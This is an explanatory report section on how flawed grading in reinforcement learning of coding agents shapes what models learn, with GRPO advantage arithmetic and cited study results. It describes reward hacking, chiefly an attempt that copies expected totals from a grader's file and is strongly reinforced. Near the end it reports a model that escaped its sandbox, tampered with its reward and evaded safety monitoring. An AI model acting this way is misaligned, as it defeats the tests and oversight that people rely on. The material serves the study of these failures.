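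### How a score becomes a lesson

In training, the score determines what the model learns, whereas a wrong benchmark score leaves the model unchanged. False rejections and false acceptances can have very different effects on that learning.

A common training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt with the average of the group. If $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, $\bar r$ is the group's average and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its rewards, the attempt's *advantage* is

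$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}.$$

A positive advantage makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in that attempt, and a negative one makes it less likely. If every attempt gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

In one version of the invented task of adding up customers' orders, the grader expects an exchange rate that the instruction never gives. The model makes eight attempts, guesses a different rate each time and always fails. All eight rewards are 0, so the model learns nothing and the flaw only wastes computing time.

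Now suppose that the grader's expected totals are in a temporary folder. One of the eight attempts finds the file and copies the totals, while the other seven try to solve the task and fail. The average reward is 1/8 = 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331. The attempt that copied the totals has an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331, or about +2.65, and each of the others has an advantage of about −0.38. Training on this task can only teach the model to look for the file.

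More generally, if $k$ of eight attempts pass, each passing attempt has an advantage of $\sqrt{(8-k)/k}$ and each failing one has $-\sqrt{k/(8-k)}$. The rarer a success is, the more strongly the method reinforces it. This helps a model learn from a rare correct solution to a hard task, but the method reinforces a rare shortcut just as strongly because the calculation uses only the scores. Some training recipes skip the division by $\sigma$, which changes the size of the advantages but not their signs.

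| Attempts that pass | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None pass | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 8 | 0 | None fail |

Weak tests cause a milder version of the same problem. Suppose six attempts pass, but three of those patches are wrong. All six get the same advantage of +0.58, so training reinforces the wrong patches as much as the right ones.

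False rejections can also teach a model something harmful if they affect only some of the correct attempts. Zhang, Xu and colleagues give an example from the data library pandas. The issue asked for a deprecation warning but did not specify the text, while the hidden test required the developers' exact sentence. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. Two reproduced the sentence and passed, while four others failed only because their wording was different. The formula gives the two passing attempts an advantage of +1.73 and those four −0.58. Training on this group therefore taught the model to reproduce a sentence it could not have worked out from the issue.

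An overly strict test is thus harmless to the model only when every attempt fails. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite research by Egashira and colleagues, which found that systematically rejecting correct solutions mainly delays learning, while systematically accepting wrong ones can stall learning or make it collapse.

### Why a pass-rate filter keeps the harmful tasks

In the orders example, a filter would remove the task if all eight attempts failed, since the model would learn nothing from it. If one attempt copied the answer, the pass rate would be 12.5%, well above the minimum that interviewees wanted. The filter would then keep the task, and training on it would teach the model to cheat.

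Making more attempts does not solve this. Suppose a task is impossible to solve honestly, but the model finds a shortcut in 2% of its attempts. With 64 attempts, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%. With 128, it is about 92%. Extra attempts keep more hard but fair tasks from being discarded, along with more impossible tasks that have a rare shortcut.

As the model uses the shortcut more often during training, the task's pass rate rises. From the pass rate alone, the model seems to be learning a difficult skill. One interviewee suggested replacing tasks once their pass rate reaches about 70%, but by then the model would have learned the shortcut thoroughly.

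Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that such a filter does little against overly strict tests. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 512 SWE-Gym tasks, 142 of which had tests that reject correct fixes. The model had failed 57 of those 142 tasks in all eight initial attempts. Those 57 tasks made up 11.1% of the groups of attempts during training, but only 0.9% of the groups the model could learn from, which were those with differing rewards.

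The other 85 flawed tasks supplied 19.5% of the groups that affected learning. A filter that drops never-solved tasks would therefore remove 40% of the flawed tasks but only about 4% of the learning that came from them. In separate runs that used such a filter, flawed tasks still supplied 19.9% of the groups that affected learning.

The filter also discards some good tasks. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues kept tasks that had passed their audit but had never been solved, the model eventually earned rewards on some of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees recommended including a few tasks with a pass rate of zero, since the model may learn to solve them later.

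### Effects on the trained model

Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested whether removing flawed rewards produces a better model. They trained the same model on different sets of 512 tasks, three times on each set, and measured the share of held-out tasks it solved from SWE-bench Verified and the revised SWE-Bench Pro.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 57.2% | 53.8% |
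| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original tasks with a pass-rate filter | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited tasks with added tests | 62.6% | 57.3% |

The audited tasks had the same mix of difficulty as the original ones, so the 2.4- and 2.7-point gains probably did not come from easier training. The gains are modest compared with the variation between runs, and the results of individual runs overlapped on each benchmark. Averaged over the two benchmarks, however, every run on audited tasks gained more than any run on the original tasks. The pass-rate filter did not produce a similar gain.

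Adding tests to catch wrong patches made no detectable difference, but Liu and colleagues found a much clearer benefit. They trained a smaller model on 4,889 tasks whose original tests had accepted wrong patches, once with those tests and once with stronger ones. The model trained with the stronger tests solved 59.1% of held-out SWE-bench Verified tasks after 200 training steps, compared with at most 55.5% in 350 steps with the original tests.

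The two results do not necessarily conflict. Zhang, Xu and colleagues added tests to only 143 of their 512 tasks, and the new tests caught about a quarter of the wrong patches they sampled. Liu and colleagues chose tasks with weak tests and strengthened the tests for every task. But they trained only once with each set of tests, so chance may account for some of the difference. In both studies, the held-out benchmarks can also accept wrong patches, so their scores may understate the benefit of stronger tests.

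A model's score can fall when its training improves, so a company that looks only at pass rates may prefer a model that cheats more. The Qwen Team trained one version of a model normally and another with a monitor that penalised suspicious shortcuts. On three versions of SWE-bench, the normal model passed an average of 68.8% of runs and the monitored model 61.1%. When the team counted passes with a detected shortcut as failures, the normal model's score fell to 40.2%, while the monitored model's fell only to 60.5%.

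The size of that improvement is uncertain because the team used the same monitor to penalise the model and to measure the result, so the model could have learned to use shortcuts that the monitor missed. The team tried to prevent this by regularly reviewing new attempts and adding recurring shortcuts to the monitor's list.

Reward hacking in training may also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. According to Anthropic, environments that are vulnerable to cheating, or impossible to solve without it, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. To test this, the company trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of its own environments that it knew to be hackable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It also tampered with its own reward and repeatedly tried to evade safety monitoring so that it could cheat. It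 misbehaved more than the version from before this training and more than several of Anthropic's public models.

Anthropic suspects that flaws remaining in its training environments contributed to incidents in 2026 in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during evaluations. The experiment makes this more plausible, but every environment in it was hackable, so it does not show how much a model would change if only a small share of its training environments had such flaws.
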